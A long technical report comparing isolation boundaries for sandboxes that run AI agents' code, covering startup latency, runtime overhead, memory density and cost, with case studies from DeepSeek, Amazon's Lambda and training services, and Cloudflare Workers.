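Cloudflare lets the customer's own code intercept every web request that leaves the container, so that code can serve as a credential broker. This protection is separate from the virtual machine, and choosing AWS for its speed could also mean losing it. Alchemy says AWS's MicroVMs can't intercept requests this way natively, and calls the feature a serious reason to accept Cloudflare's slower starts when running untrusted code.

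### Milliseconds and seconds

AWS's *Using Lambda MicroVMs as a sandbox for Claude Managed Agents* advertises "sub-second startup". Alchemy measured median startup times of about three seconds on the same service. Both figures can be correct if AWS counts only the time the machine takes to resume, because Alchemy's also includes the request to AWS, the connection to the new machine and a reply from the program inside.

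Reported startup times for Firecracker alone range from a tenth of a second to more than three seconds, depending on which steps testers timed. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), a paper presenting a competing system called Edera, measured 2.4 seconds for Firecracker. According to the paper, this is higher than Firecracker's published figure because it covers starting a whole container, while the published figure covers only booting the virtual machine.

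| Clock starts | Clock stops | Time | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVM begins to boot | MicroVM is ready | 0.11 s | agentkernel |
| User issues a command | Output appears, using a warm pool | 0.195 s | agentkernel |
| User issues a command | New microVM has run it and shut down | 0.8 s | agentkernel |
| MicroVM begins to initialise | Container inside it has started | 2.4 s | *Goldilocks Isolation* |
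| Customer asks AWS for a microVM | opencode inside it opens a session | 3.4 s | Alchemy |

The testers used different machines and started and stopped timing at different points, so the table can't show how long each extra stage takes. It does show that a startup time means little unless its start and end points are stated. Even agentkernel's breakdown of the 800 milliseconds into booting, running and shutting down accounts for less than 230 milliseconds.

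Some advertised comparisons count different steps in each product's startup time. Rivet's *Benchmarks* gives a median cold start of 4.8 milliseconds for Rivet's own product, agentOS, and 440 milliseconds for the hosting company E2B. Rivet ran agentOS on a desktop computer, but the E2B figure comes from a public test of a remote service, so it includes network time and the time E2B's systems take to find a machine.

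The sandboxes that start fastest often do less. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Agrawal said that an isolate starts in about a millisecond and a container in a few seconds. But a container gives an agent a Linux system where it can clone a repository and install packages. Hyperlight, another sandbox in agentkernel's tests, can provide a prepared microVM in 0.2 microseconds, but it takes 68 milliseconds to start a new one. It also runs only WebAssembly, so a coding agent couldn't use it for ordinary shell commands.

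### Comparisons across providers

Startup delays add up during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and is rewarded for the attempts that succeed. Each attempt is called a rollout, and a coding rollout normally needs a clean sandbox. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, Pešut and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supplying these sandboxes. All the authors work at Daytona, which sells hosted sandboxes.

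The experiment compared single containers, a hosted sandbox, full virtual machines from a cloud provider, and containers under Kubernetes, a system that spreads containers over many machines. Each of three workloads ran 100 times on each setup. The lightest was a minimal command, the next was inspecting code in a repository already in place, and the heaviest was cloning a Python project, patching a bug and running its tests. The hosted sandbox was ready for its first command soonest, followed by the single container, Kubernetes and the cloud virtual machine.

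The slowest cold start took up to 110 times as long as the fastest. On the heaviest workload, the gap between the cloud virtual machine and the hosted sandbox narrowed to a factor of about 1.9, because every setup also spent time on the task. For 150 fixed actions, the fastest setup took 23.4 seconds and the slowest 42.5, or 1.8 times as long. Across a million such rollouts, the paper's projected difference is 5,316 hours of machine time.

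Rivet lists Daytona's March 2026 prices as $0.0504 an hour per virtual processor and $0.0162 an hour per gibibyte of memory. At those prices, the projected total of 5,316 hours would cost about $354 for a sandbox with one of each. Coding tasks may need several times as much processor and memory. The projection leaves out the chips that run and train the model, which could cost more than the sandboxes and may sit idle while sandboxes start.

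The 110-fold gap is weak evidence of how much startup time stronger isolation adds. The slowest setup was a full cloud virtual machine, and the study has no separate category for microVMs. It also doesn't specify whether its hosted sandbox was a container or a virtual machine, and Daytona's *Isolation* shows that the company sells both. The hosted sandbox started faster than a single plain container, which suggests that preparation and scheduling mattered more than the overhead of the isolation itself. Graviet and colleagues recommend warm pools that already hold the right image, repository and packages.

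ComputeSDK runs public benchmarks on many more hosts. Its *How the Numbers Are Made* describes launching 100 sandboxes at once and timing each from the request to its first successful command. On 1 December 2026, the median times in its *Burst TTI* ranged from 0.06 seconds at Isorun to 27.38 seconds at Sandbox0, where only 24% of launches succeeded. The ranking counts virtual machines, containers and bare machines alike as sandboxes, so sorting by speed doesn't show a buyer how strong the isolation is.

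Sandboxes that start faster don't always finish a job faster. In the burst test, the median start time was 0.33 seconds on Daytona and 5.27 on Upstash. ComputeSDK's *Benchmarks* (2026) times a longer job, which involves cloning opencode's repository, installing its packages and checking its code for type errors. On 27 November, this job took 81 seconds on Daytona and 61 on Upstash, with a range of 34 to 224 seconds across the 30 hosts. In an earlier run, from September, which ComputeSDK split into stages, E2B took 72 seconds, including 49 for installing packages and checking types. Those two stages depend heavily on processor, disk and network speed, whatever isolation boundary the host uses.

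Individual results also vary a lot. ComputeSDK runs the longer job only once per host in each round, and Modal's time fell from 98 seconds in September to 47 in November. ComputeSDK publishes its code and raw results, so hosts and customers can check them, but it also has money at stake. Its *Sandbox Benchmarks* (2026) offers ranked hosts daily tests, reruns on demand and early access to results, and the company runs a service that sends customers' work to sandbox providers.

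### Overhead once the sandbox is running

An isolation boundary can still slow each operation after startup. gVisor's *Performance Guide* explains that the delay gVisor adds to system calls slows a program most when it does little work between them. The guide's example is Redis, a database that mostly reads a request, changes a value and sends a reply. Small Redis operations slow down a great deal, and larger ones slow down proportionally less.

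gVisor (2021) reported that at Ant, a Chinese financial technology company, 70% of the applications running on gVisor had less than 1% overhead, and another 25% had less than 3%. Engineers had spent considerable effort finding and removing bottlenecks, especially in the applications Ant valued most, so a team that simply turns on gVisor for a coding agent may not see overhead this low.

*Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on securing AI agents in healthcare, reports the overhead of running agents under gVisor. Opening a network connection took 2 to 5 milliseconds longer, at most 1% of the 500 to 3,000 milliseconds that each model reply took. Sequential file reads were 20–40% slower. This hardly affected those agents, which spent their time waiting for the model, but a coding agent that searches a large repository would be slowed more.

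File measurements need particular care. *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance* (2026) found that writing through an ordinary container's layered file system ran at only 11–15% of the speed of writing to a separately attached volume. That storage setting makes a much bigger difference than gVisor's 20–40%. In *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results*, an August 2026 post to a gVisor mailing list, a user reported that gVisor was five to six times faster than an ordinary container on a disk test and asked what could explain such an unexpectedly large difference. One plausible cause is that the two setups weren't doing the same disk work.

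Stronger isolation can also make performance steadier. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) ran one memory-intensive program for 80 minutes and added a competing one every ten minutes, up to seven. gVisor started out slower than an ordinary container because it translates memory addresses twice. Both slowed as competitors were added, because the programs shared a lock in the host's kernel. The program in Firecracker kept its speed because its microVM had obtained the memory it needed from the host soon after booting, and the guest kernel allocated that memory from then on.

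The share of time a coding agent spends running tools limits how much sandbox overhead can slow its tasks. In *AgentCgroup*, running tools took 13–24% of total task time. If a sandbox made every tool call 40% slower, the task would take about 5–10% longer. Builds that make huge numbers of system calls could slow down by more than 40%, so some jobs could exceed this estimate.

### The boundary's own share

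Two of the tests changed the isolation boundary and held more of the other conditions constant. In *Goldilocks Isolation*, Docker started a container in 0.57 seconds and gVisor in 0.68. Kata Containers, which puts each container in a small virtual machine, took 1.9 seconds, and Firecracker took 2.4. Compared with Docker, gVisor added about a tenth of a second and the virtual machines added 1.3 to 1.8 seconds. The paper presents Edera, which was faster than both virtual machines, so there was some incentive to make them look slow.

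agentkernel got the opposite order on a Linux server, with a Firecracker microVM ready in 110 milliseconds and a Docker container in 155. Its microVM had once needed 961 milliseconds. Most of the improvement came from telling the guest kernel not to look for an old type of keyboard and mouse port. A team that tried Firecracker with the standard settings could easily have concluded that virtual machines are slow.

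Across the two tests, the effect of replacing Docker with a microVM ranged from a slightly faster startup to one 1.8 seconds slower. Preparing packages in advance saved Readie's users about 16 seconds without changing the gVisor boundary. Scheduling and load can have an even larger effect. On Cloudflare, the same trivial server in the same kind of virtual machine took a median of 1.7 seconds to start and 47.3 seconds at worst. Teams that find strong sandboxes slow may mostly be waiting for images and queues, and moving to plain containers wouldn't shorten either wait.

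A loss of 1.8 seconds matters more for some jobs than for others. Suppose that each step of an agent's work takes two seconds for the model to respond and one second to run a command. Using the startup times from *Goldilocks Isolation*, and one sandbox for the whole job, the totals are:

| Steps | Docker | Firecracker | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 s | 5.4 s | 51% |
| 10 | 30.6 s | 32.4 s | 6% |
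| 150 | 450.6 s | 452.4 s | 0.4% |

The 150-step job takes seven and a half minutes, close to the median task in *AgentCgroup*, so nobody would notice the extra 1.8 seconds. The Daytona study excluded the model's response time, and including it has a similar effect. Adding two seconds per step raises the fastest setup's time from 23.4 to 323.4 seconds and the slowest setup's from 42.5 to 342.5. The slowest then takes 6% longer than the fastest, down from 82%.

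In a long job, a delay on every command matters more than extra startup time. If a sandbox added a tenth of a second to each command, a job with 150 commands would take 15 seconds longer, about eight times the extra startup time.

Startup time matters most when each piece of code gets a new sandbox. Creating one for each of the 150 steps would add 1.8 seconds every time, or more than four and a half minutes overall. For a 50-millisecond Python call, the kind of work that *Sandlock* is designed to start in under 10 milliseconds, Firecracker's delay would last more than 30 times as long as the call itself. Teams in this position have good reason to prefer lighter isolation, unless they can safely reuse a sandbox or restore one from a snapshot. AWS's customers get snapshots automatically, but a team that runs its own microVMs has to build and maintain the system that makes them.

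## What isolation costs in production: density, memory and price

A slow start happens once, but a sandbox uses memory on its host for as long as it exists. If stronger isolation needs more memory per sandbox, fewer sandboxes fit on each machine and the operator has to pay for more machines. Density, the number of sandboxes one machine runs at once, therefore accounts for a large part of isolation's running cost.

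### DeepSeek's sandbox platform

The best account of a production system comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the lab's models run code during training and testing. The platform consists of units, each with nearly 160 servers (nodes), about 30,000 processor cores and 250 terabytes of memory. On a typical day, one unit serves about 3 million sandboxes, with about 380,000 running at once at the peak.

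DSec offers containers, Firecracker microVMs and full virtual machines, and whoever submits a job picks one. Most software engineering work runs in containers because they start quickly and many fit on one machine. The paper recommends microVMs for security-sensitive tasks.

Most of these sandboxes do very little most of the time because they are waiting for the model's next command. In a week's data from early 2026, about 90% of both containers and microVMs used an average of no more than 5% of the processor time they had requested. DeepSeek therefore overcommits its nodes, allocating more processor time and memory to sandboxes in total than the machine has. Nodes have run stably with at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs.

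The fourfold difference between the two density figures does not necessarily mean that a microVM takes up four times as much of a machine as a container. The two kinds of sandbox do different work, and Huang and colleagues present both figures as densities they have demonstrated, not as hard limits. In a one-day sample, the peaks per node were 1,048 containers and 524 microVMs, a ratio of two.

Memory is harder to share than processor time. When a sandbox goes idle, another on the same machine can use the processor immediately, but the idle sandbox's files and running programs stay in memory until it ends. The median container lasted 17.4 minutes and the median microVM 15.5, and 1% of each lasted more than three hours.

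### Many containers in one virtual machine

DeepSeek runs many containers inside each virtual machine, which spreads the overhead of one guest kernel over many sandboxes. Code that breaks out of a container and takes over that kernel still has to escape the virtual machine to reach the host. The other containers in the virtual machine aren't protected, though, because they share the same kernel.

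Ordinary agent commands have crashed such kernels. One agent ran grep, a standard text search, on everything from the root directory down. When the search reached a special file that the kernel uses to report on memory, it triggered a kernel bug and crashed the kernel. Another agent, working on a hacking exercise, crashed its own kernel by running its attack commands in its own container instead of sending them to the target machine. Huang and colleagues describe both as mistakes, not attempts to do damage.

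A crash like this ends every job that depends on the kernel. DeepSeek limits the damage by keeping different users' jobs apart, which reduces density somewhat. The jobs are all DeepSeek's own, so the company bears nearly all the loss from this kind of failure. That gives it good reason to weigh crashes properly against memory use, and it still runs most software engineering work in containers.

### Why idle microVMs hold so much memory

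Some of the extra memory a microVM uses holds duplicate data and adds nothing to security. The host and the guest kernel can each cache the same file, so if hundreds of microVMs read the same system files, the host can hold hundreds of copies in memory.

MicroVMs are also slow to return memory to the host. When a program inside one exits, the guest kernel marks the program's memory as free, but the host can't give that memory to another sandbox until the guest reports it as free. Guests tend to have more memory than they need, so they seldom need to clear old file data from it.

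DeepSeek reduced both kinds of waste without changing the kernel. It removed the duplicates by letting guests read shared system files directly from the host's copy, which cut peak memory use by 40.2% in a test on a real training workload. It recovered idle memory by running a monitor in each guest that discards file data that hasn't been used for a while. The guest then reports the free blocks to the host. This barely changed the peak, but it cut total memory use over the test by 21.2%.

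Direct reading raised peak processor use from 26.5% to 41.4%. Each guest also needs memory to keep track of the shared files, equal to 1/64 of the size of the disk that holds them, or 2 gigabytes for a 128-gigabyte disk. DeepSeek uses direct reading for system files that never change and the monitor for larger disks that sandboxes can write to.

In *Tide*, Wu, Liao and Gu (2026) found another source of wasted memory. The program that runs an agent stays alive for the whole task, while each tool it calls soon exits. The guest kernel mixes their data in the same two-megabyte blocks, so one piece of live data can stop the host from recovering a whole block. Tide gives each tool its own blocks and returns them to the host when the tool exits. It also moves the agent program's memory to disk during long waits for the model. On six tasks with three coding agents, Tide used 34–45% less memory than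 Firecracker with free-memory reporting switched on, and the tasks took 1–5% longer.

These savings don't weaken the boundary, but they take engineering work. If memory limits DeepSeek's nodes, and its 800 microVMs per node already depend on removing duplicates from memory, a team with the same servers that hadn't done this work would fit only about 480 per node. MicroVMs would cost that team much more than they cost DeepSeek, and it might reasonably choose containers.

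### Comparisons on the same server

In *BunshinRL*, Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues (2026) ran the same recorded tasks in containers and in Firecracker microVMs on one server. At peak, the microVMs used about 1.35 times as much memory as the containers on desktop tasks and about 1.75 times as much on tasks involving a shopping website, well below the fourfold difference in DeepSeek's densities. The desktop tasks also took 1.2 times as long in microVMs, partly because the host and guest kernels both have to schedule every process.

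Even these gaps depend on a new way of copying a running container so that the copies share memory until one of them changes it. With CRIU, an existing tool, an original container and 16 copies took 17.8 gigabytes of memory, more than the 12.3 gigabytes that the same number of sandboxes took in microVMs. With the new method, the containers took 10.0 gigabytes.

BunshinRL uses containers, a lighter isolation boundary, partly to save memory, and describes their isolation as sufficient for web and desktop tasks. Whether the boundary is too light depends on what the tasks can reach.

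The gap should be widest for small jobs, because a guest kernel needs some memory however little the sandbox does. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) measured simple container sandboxes at about 50 megabytes when idle and 200 at their peak. If a guest kernel added 100 megabytes, it would triple the idle sandbox's memory use, but it would make little difference to a sandbox with a few gigabytes of browser and office software.

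How an operator allocates its machines can matter as much as which isolation boundary it chooses. According to *VenusRL* (2026), operators that admit sandboxes by the memory they request leave nearly 90% of physical memory unused. *TideSand* (Li, Li et al., 2026) compared this kind of full reservation with a scheduler that delays each command until the server has room for it. The scheduler completed 3.8 to 10 times as many commands per server-hour. An operator that still reserves everything in full could gain at least as much from better scheduling as from replacing microVMs with containers at DeepSeek's ratio.

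Li and colleagues used containers, but microVMs can share memory this way too. The microVM platform AgentENV, by its own account, allocates 9.6 times as much memory as its machines have. Overcommitting memory crudely, however, crowds sandboxes and slows them down. In a benchmark that rewards agents for writing fast code, this changed scores by an average of 77%.

### The cost of one run

Assume that a node costs $12 an hour and is always full, and that a typical run lasts 16 minutes, between DeepSeek's two medians.

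| | Containers | MicroVMs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes per node | 3,200 | 800 | |
| Cost per sandbox-hour | 0.4 cents | 1.5 cents | 1.1 cents |
| Cost per run | 0.1 cents | 0.4 cents | 0.3 cents |
| Cost of 3 million runs a day | $3,000 | $12,000 | $9,000 |

The densities from the one-day sample also give a difference of 1.1 cents per sandbox-hour. If a microVM needed only 1.75 times as much of a node as a container, and a node still held 3,200 containers, the difference would fall to 0.3 cents.

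But the two kinds of node may not use the same hardware. In DeepSeek's tests, the microVM nodes were whole servers, while the container nodes were virtual machines with half as many processor cores and a third of the memory. If production nodes differ in the same way, the comparison understates the relative cost of microVMs. If the smaller node costs $12 and the larger one $24, the difference is 2.6 cents per sandbox-hour.

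The assumption that nodes are always full matters more. Sandboxes arrive in bursts, with single jobs requesting as many as 32,000, and the operator needs enough machines for the busiest moment. A peak of 380,000 sandboxes would need about 119 nodes at container density and 475 at microVM density. Keeping the extra 356 nodes running all day would cost about $103,000, or 3.4 cents per run. DeepSeek avoids some of this cost by sending part of its peak load to rented cloud machines, so the extra cost for its workload is probably between 0.3 and 3.4 cents per run.

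Kernel crashes offset some of the containers' cost advantage. One node with 3,200 containers saves $36 an hour by replacing four microVM nodes. If a crash ended all 3,200 runs and wasted ten cents of model time in each, it would cost $320, or about nine hours of savings.

### Next to the price of the model

Each run also incurs a charge for the model. Li and colleagues compiled list prices for October 2026, which are set per million tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes). For a run that uses a million tokens, the model would cost $4 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and 20 cents with its GPT-6 Luna, assuming three tokens read for each one written.

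| Extra cost of a microVM, per run | Share of a $4 model bill (Sol) | Share of a 20-cent model bill (Luna) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 cents (nodes always full) | 0.08% | 1.5% |
| 3.4 cents (enough nodes for the peak) | 0.9% | 17% |

The cost difference would be too small to notice in the total bill if the model is expensive, but it might be noticeable if the model is cheap and the fleet often sits idle.

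The whole sandbox can cost much more than these percentages suggest. Li and colleagues ran three OpenAI models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks. Processors and memory accounted for 16.4% of the total cost with GPT-6 Sol, 33.5% with GPT-6.1 Sol and 74.2% with GPT-6 Luna. A team would pay most of that sandbox cost whichever isolation boundary it chose. But a 10% increase in sandbox costs would raise the total by about 7% with Luna, compared with less than 2% with GPT-6 Sol.

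The pressure to weaken isolation may grow as models get cheaper, because a fixed extra cost for isolation becomes a larger part of the bill. Among models that score at least 50% on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench, the lowest price fell from $4.50 per million tokens for those released in November 2025 to 11 cents for those released in July 2026. Over the past year, the price of Fargate, Amazon's service for running containers, stayed about the same.

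### Amazon's training service

In training, the model usually accounts for most of the cost. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a service at Amazon that created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks for training coding agents. At list prices, the sandboxes cost 1.7–4.0% as much as the GPUs, the chips that run and train the model. Even if stronger isolation doubled the cost of the sandboxes, the combined cost would rise by less than 4%.

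Sandman nevertheless uses ordinary containers. Code written by the model runs as root, the user with full administrative rights, and shares a kernel with other jobs on the same server. Yan and colleagues point out that microVMs need either bare-metal servers or nested virtualization, and that gVisor only partly supports the packet filter they use to block outgoing traffic. They don't give cost as the reason for using containers, and they hadn't measured what gVisor would cost.

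The team had started on AgentCore Code Interpreter, a hosted Amazon service. Wu and colleagues say that AgentCore uses microVMs. At the time, Code Interpreter offered only one sandbox size and didn't accept custom images. Its default limit was 1,000 sessions at once, while one of the team's later training campaigns needed up to 1,728. Limits on how quickly sessions could stop caused some tasks to time out. These compatibility and capacity limits led the team to move from microVMs to a shared kernel. Engineers may leave money out of their published reasons, but price is an unlikely explanation here because sandboxes are a small share of the bill.

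The team did accept some protections that slowed sandbox creation. Its rules for incoming and outgoing network traffic raised the median time to create a sandbox from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds, about as much delay as a virtual machine added in *Goldilocks Isolation*. Amazon applies both sets of rules by default to its software engineering sandboxes.

Avoiding startup delays can also take more processor time. In three pairs of training runs, each on 16 GPUs, Yan and colleagues tested a warm pool of sandboxes for grading, the stage that tests an agent's finished code. The pool cut the typical wait for a grading sandbox from 6.2 seconds to 0.12, but the runs reserved 2.46 times as many processor hours as they did without it, mainly because many sandboxes sat idle. The sandboxes were ordinary containers, so the increase came from the demand for speed rather than from isolation.

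At Amazon's list prices, the extra hours cost about $20 per run, or $40 if the servers run out of memory before processors. The 16 GPUs cost about $320 an hour, so the pool would pay for itself if it shortened a run by four to eight minutes. The experiment couldn't establish that it did, because after the first training step the difference in speed was too small and variable to distinguish from zero. In simulations based on recorded runs, discarding idle sandboxes after 5 minutes instead of 35 lowered the cost by roughly halving the idle time, and the pool still served at least 94.5% of requests.

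### Renting hardware that can run microVMs

Most rented servers are themselves virtual machines. A customer can run a microVM on one only if the cloud provider supports nested virtualization, which gives the virtual machine access to the processor's virtualization features. Otherwise, the customer has to rent a bare-metal server, which is a whole physical machine.

Until February 2026, Amazon's cloud customers had to rent bare-metal servers to run their own virtual machines, according to devamazonaws' copy of the company's announcement, *Amazon EC2 supports nested virtualization on virtual Amazon EC2 instances* (2026). Akaike writes in *I tried nested virtualization which is now available* that even the smallest bare-metal servers were quite expensive compared with other types. A company with thousands of sandboxes could spread that expense over all of them, but a team with twenty would have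 had to rent far more server capacity than it needed.

Amazon then enabled nested virtualization on three families of Intel servers, C8i, M8i and R8i (The Stack, *aws finally adds nested virtualisation*). Techstrong IT reported that some competing clouds already offered it. Nesting slows programs down, usually by an estimated 5–15% for processor-heavy work and possibly more for disk- or network-heavy work, according to sjramblings' blog post *AWS Finally Launches Nested Virtualisation on EC2*. Sandboxes like DeepSeek's, which are mostly idle, would lose little processor time overall, though long builds would be noticeably slower.

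Companies keep using older servers after better ones become available. In October 2026, Amazon's training cluster still used four server families, three of them from older generations than the ones that gained nested virtualization in February, though Yan and colleagues ran microVMs on the newest family for a comparison test. As companies replace older servers, hardware should become less of an obstacle, and teams that stay with containers will increasingly do so for other reasons.

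### Staff time

Suppose an engineer costs $300,000 a year. At a saving of 0.3 cents per run, choosing containers over microVMs would save that much after 100 million runs, or about 274,000 runs a day for a year. One DeepSeek unit handles eleven times as many runs a day. A team with 10,000 runs a day would save about $11,000 a year, which is roughly two weeks of the engineer's time. The effort of setting up and maintaining microVMs could easily outweigh that difference in computing costs, so cheaper servers wouldn't change the team's decision much.

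Few published figures show how many staff hours it takes to run sandboxes. Yan and colleagues record 41 operational problems with their causes and fixes, including bursts of requests that overwhelmed shared services and sandboxes that kept running after a job had abandoned them. Sandman had these problems with ordinary containers, so a large sandbox fleet needs a good deal of staff time whichever isolation boundary it uses.

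Switching to gVisor also takes engineering work. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, report that Tencent, the Chinese technology company, ran more than 74,000 side-by-side comparisons of gVisor and ordinary containers, and fixed problems that real workloads exposed. Tencent runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day, so the effort per sandbox is tiny, but a small company would struggle to justify the same work.

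### What buyers pay

Renting hosted sandboxes avoids most of this work. The table compares prices for a sandbox with two virtual processors (vCPUs) and eight gibibytes of memory, the usual size in Amazon's training runs. The Amazon price uses the official October 2026 rate of $4.75 an hour for a server with 96 vCPUs and 192 gibibytes of memory. The Daytona price uses the March 2026 rates that Rivet lists.

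| | Per sandbox-hour | Per vCPU-hour, including memory |
|---|---|---|
| Own containers on an Amazon server, if processors run out first | 9.9 cents | 5.0 cents |
| Own containers on an Amazon server, if memory runs out first | 19.8 cents | 9.9 cents |
| Daytona hosted sandbox | 23.0 cents | 11.5 cents |

The hosted sandbox costs only slightly more than a self-managed container on a server whose memory is full, and its price includes running the platform. Any charge for isolation isn't broken out. Daytona sells both containers and virtual machines, but Rivet's list gives a single rate per processor and per gibibyte, so a buyer comparing hosts on that list would see no premium for stronger isolation.

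The host, however, has a financial interest in the isolation boundary even when the buyer pays the same price. A host that charges for the capacity each customer requests can sell idle capacity more than once. Li and colleagues note that E2B can overcommit memory and that Modal, another host, lets sandboxes use spare processor time beyond what they reserved.

A sandbox with one vCPU and one gibibyte of memory brings in 6.7 cents an hour at Daytona's rates. At DeepSeek's densities and $12 per node, running it would cost the host 0.4 cents as a container or 1.5 cents as a microVM, so the host could keep an extra 17% of the price by using containers. Commercial customers may keep their sandboxes busier than DeepSeek's models do, which would raise both costs. But a saving of that size could tempt a host whose customers don't check which type of isolation they get. If running costs weaken isolation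 in the hosted market, they are more likely to do so through the host's decisions than the customer's.

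## How serverless platforms settled the same trade-off

A serverless platform runs customers' short programs, called functions, on demand, so customers don't have to manage servers. A function may run for a fraction of a second on a machine that also runs code from hundreds of other customers (tenants). The provider hasn't reviewed any of this code. Amazon launched its serverless platform, Lambda, in 2014, so serverless providers had to weigh isolation against speed and memory well before anyone hosted coding agents.

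### Amazon gave each function its own kernel

According to Agache and colleagues, the first version of Lambda used virtual machines to separate customers and containers to separate each customer's own functions. AWS said in its 2018 announcement of Firecracker that it had dedicated machines to each customer for security. It therefore paid for virtual machines between customers for about four years before it had a cheap way to provide them. It relied on containers only where a breakout would expose a customer to its own code.

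This arrangement wasted capacity, because Amazon couldn't use the spare room on one customer's machine to run another customer's functions. Agache and colleagues explain that memory makes up about 40% of the price of a typical server, so an idle function, which uses little besides memory, should cost 40% as much as a busy one. But that is true only if Amazon can sell the spare processor time to someone else.

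Mixing customers also evens out demand. Swings in total demand relative to the average shrink by a factor of the square root of the number of unrelated workloads. Suppose each workload needs one unit of capacity on average, with a standard deviation of one unit, and Amazon keeps room for three standard deviations above the average. A workload on its own machine then needs four units, while a hundred unrelated workloads on shared machines need 100 + 3 × 10 = 130 units, or 1.3 each.

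Amazon could run different customers' functions on the same machine only if it put a strong boundary around every function. Stronger isolation could therefore save money, as long as the boundary used little memory.

None of the existing options suited Lambda. Operators make containers safer by blocking system calls, but a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224 different calls, and customers' programs fail when a call they need is blocked. Language runtimes such as V8 can't run arbitrary Linux programs, which AWS had promised to support on Lambda.

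Conventional virtual machines could run those programs safely but used too much memory. The smallest Lambda function gets 128 megabytes, so a server with a terabyte of memory has room for about 8,000 of them. QEMU adds 131 megabytes to each virtual machine, which would cut that number roughly in half. Firecracker adds about 3 megabytes, which cuts the number by about 2%. Customers also wanted faster scaling and shorter delays, and Amazon Science reports that the company couldn't provide these on conventional virtual machines.

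The paper's headline figures for Firecracker are an overhead of less than 5 megabytes, less than 125 milliseconds from the start of booting to running the customer's code, and up to 150 new microVMs a second on each host. In tests, booting took about 100 milliseconds, or about 150 including processing the request for a microVM. Amazon has overcommitted memory and processors by as much as 10 times in production and 20 times in tests.

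Amazon's engineers reached these figures mostly by removing code and features. They started with crosvm, the virtual machine monitor in Google's Chrome OS, and deleted more than half of its code. QEMU can simulate more than 40 devices, while Firecracker offers little beyond a disk, a network card, a serial port and a minimal keyboard controller for resetting the machine. Firecracker also can't boot Windows without major changes or move a running machine to another host.

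Many of these cuts also made Firecracker safer. For example, it gives the guest a simulated disk rather than access to the host's files, so the guest can't attack the host's complex file system code. Dropping features that Lambda's customers never used therefore reduced overhead without the usual loss of security.

Amazon did lose some performance with this design. In the paper's tests, Firecracker managed about 13,000 disk operations a second on hardware capable of more than 340,000 reads. Lambda functions rarely need a fast disk, but a coding agent that builds a large project might. Amazon also ran into compatibility problems. *Lightweight Virtualization for Serverless Applications*, a 2020 talk by Agache, Brooker and colleagues, reported that just turning off hyper-threading, which lets one processor core run two programs at once, exposed two bugs in a widely used web library and one in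 Amazon's own code.

By 2020, Lambda ran each function in its own microVM on machines shared by all customers, as *Benchmarking Parallelism in FaaS Platforms* (2020) describes. Virtual machines still separated customers from one another, and the isolation between a single customer's functions had become stronger. Pressure to cut costs had led Amazon to strengthen isolation overall.

### Cloudflare put many tenants in one process

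Cloudflare faced the same pressure and chose a lighter boundary. Its Workers service runs every customer's code in every Cloudflare location, so a copy is always close to the user. There were about 200 locations in 2020, some with room for only a few machines. An ordinary provider can send all of a small customer's traffic to one machine in a huge data centre, but Cloudflare had to fit thousands of active tenants on each machine. Cloudflare's *Mitigating Spectre and Other Security Threats* (2020) calculates that this left each tenant a couple of megabytes of memory, too little for a separate process.

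Bloom's *Cloud Computing without Containers*, Cloudflare's 2018 case for the design, reports that a basic JavaScript function used 35 megabytes of memory on Lambda and about 3 on Workers, where tenants share one copy of the language runtime. For 5,000 tenants, that is the difference between 175 and 15 gigabytes at every location.

Firecracker's overhead is also about 3 megabytes, but that figure covers only the monitor, while Cloudflare's covers a tenant's whole footprint. Each Firecracker microVM also needs memory for a guest kernel, a language runtime and the customer's program.

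Processor time mattered too. Many Workers finish in a fraction of a millisecond, so one core may switch between thousands of tenants in a second, and switching between processes takes much longer than switching between isolates. Cloudflare found that giving each tenant its own process could easily require ten times as much processor time, and a virtual machine for each would have needed even more memory. The company concluded that it could then have served only a few large customers.

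Bloom also reported that a million requests, each using 50 milliseconds of processor time, cost $0.50 on Workers and $1.84 on Lambda. Lambda cost more partly because it then rounded each run up to the next 100 milliseconds and charged for time spent waiting. Bloom admitted to not knowing Amazon's own costs.

This is unusually direct evidence that running costs can lead a company to choose a lighter boundary. Cloudflare knew about the alternatives and the specific risk, and it gave processor time and memory as its reasons. The tenfold figure is the company's own estimate and depends on running thousands of rarely used programs in every location. Few agent deployments work that way, since a coding agent usually keeps one sandbox for minutes.

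### The defences Cloudflare added, and the critics

The risk was Spectre, a class of attack in which a program infers secrets from traces that speculative execution leaves in a processor's caches. Operating systems can reduce leaks between processes, but Cloudflare's tenants share a process. The company aimed to slow attacks until they were no longer worth attempting.

Cloudflare's frozen clock keeps attackers from timing their own code. The company also bans multithreading, because an attacker could use a second thread as a timer. It doesn't run native programs, so attackers can't use a processor instruction that empties the cache and has almost no use except in such attacks. An attacker can still time responses from outside, but internet delays make those measurements noisy, so the attacker must repeat them many times.

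Those repetitions give Cloudflare time to react. With researchers at Graz University of Technology, some of whom had helped discover Spectre, it developed dynamic process isolation. The system monitors programs for unusual processor activity and moves suspicious ones into their own processes. In tests it wrongly flagged 0.61% of programs. If a program uses ten times as much processor time in a separate process, isolating 0.61% of programs with average usage adds about 5.5% to total processor time, while isolating all of them adds 900%. A provider that can tell which programs are dangerous can therefore get much of the protection for a small part of the added processor time.

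Cloudflare also divides tenants by trust, so a customer on the free plan never shares a process with an enterprise customer but still shares one with other less trusted tenants. Bugs in V8 are public once Google publishes a fix, so Cloudflare automated its releases. By 2020 it was installing fixes in less than 24 hours, while Chrome took 15 days.

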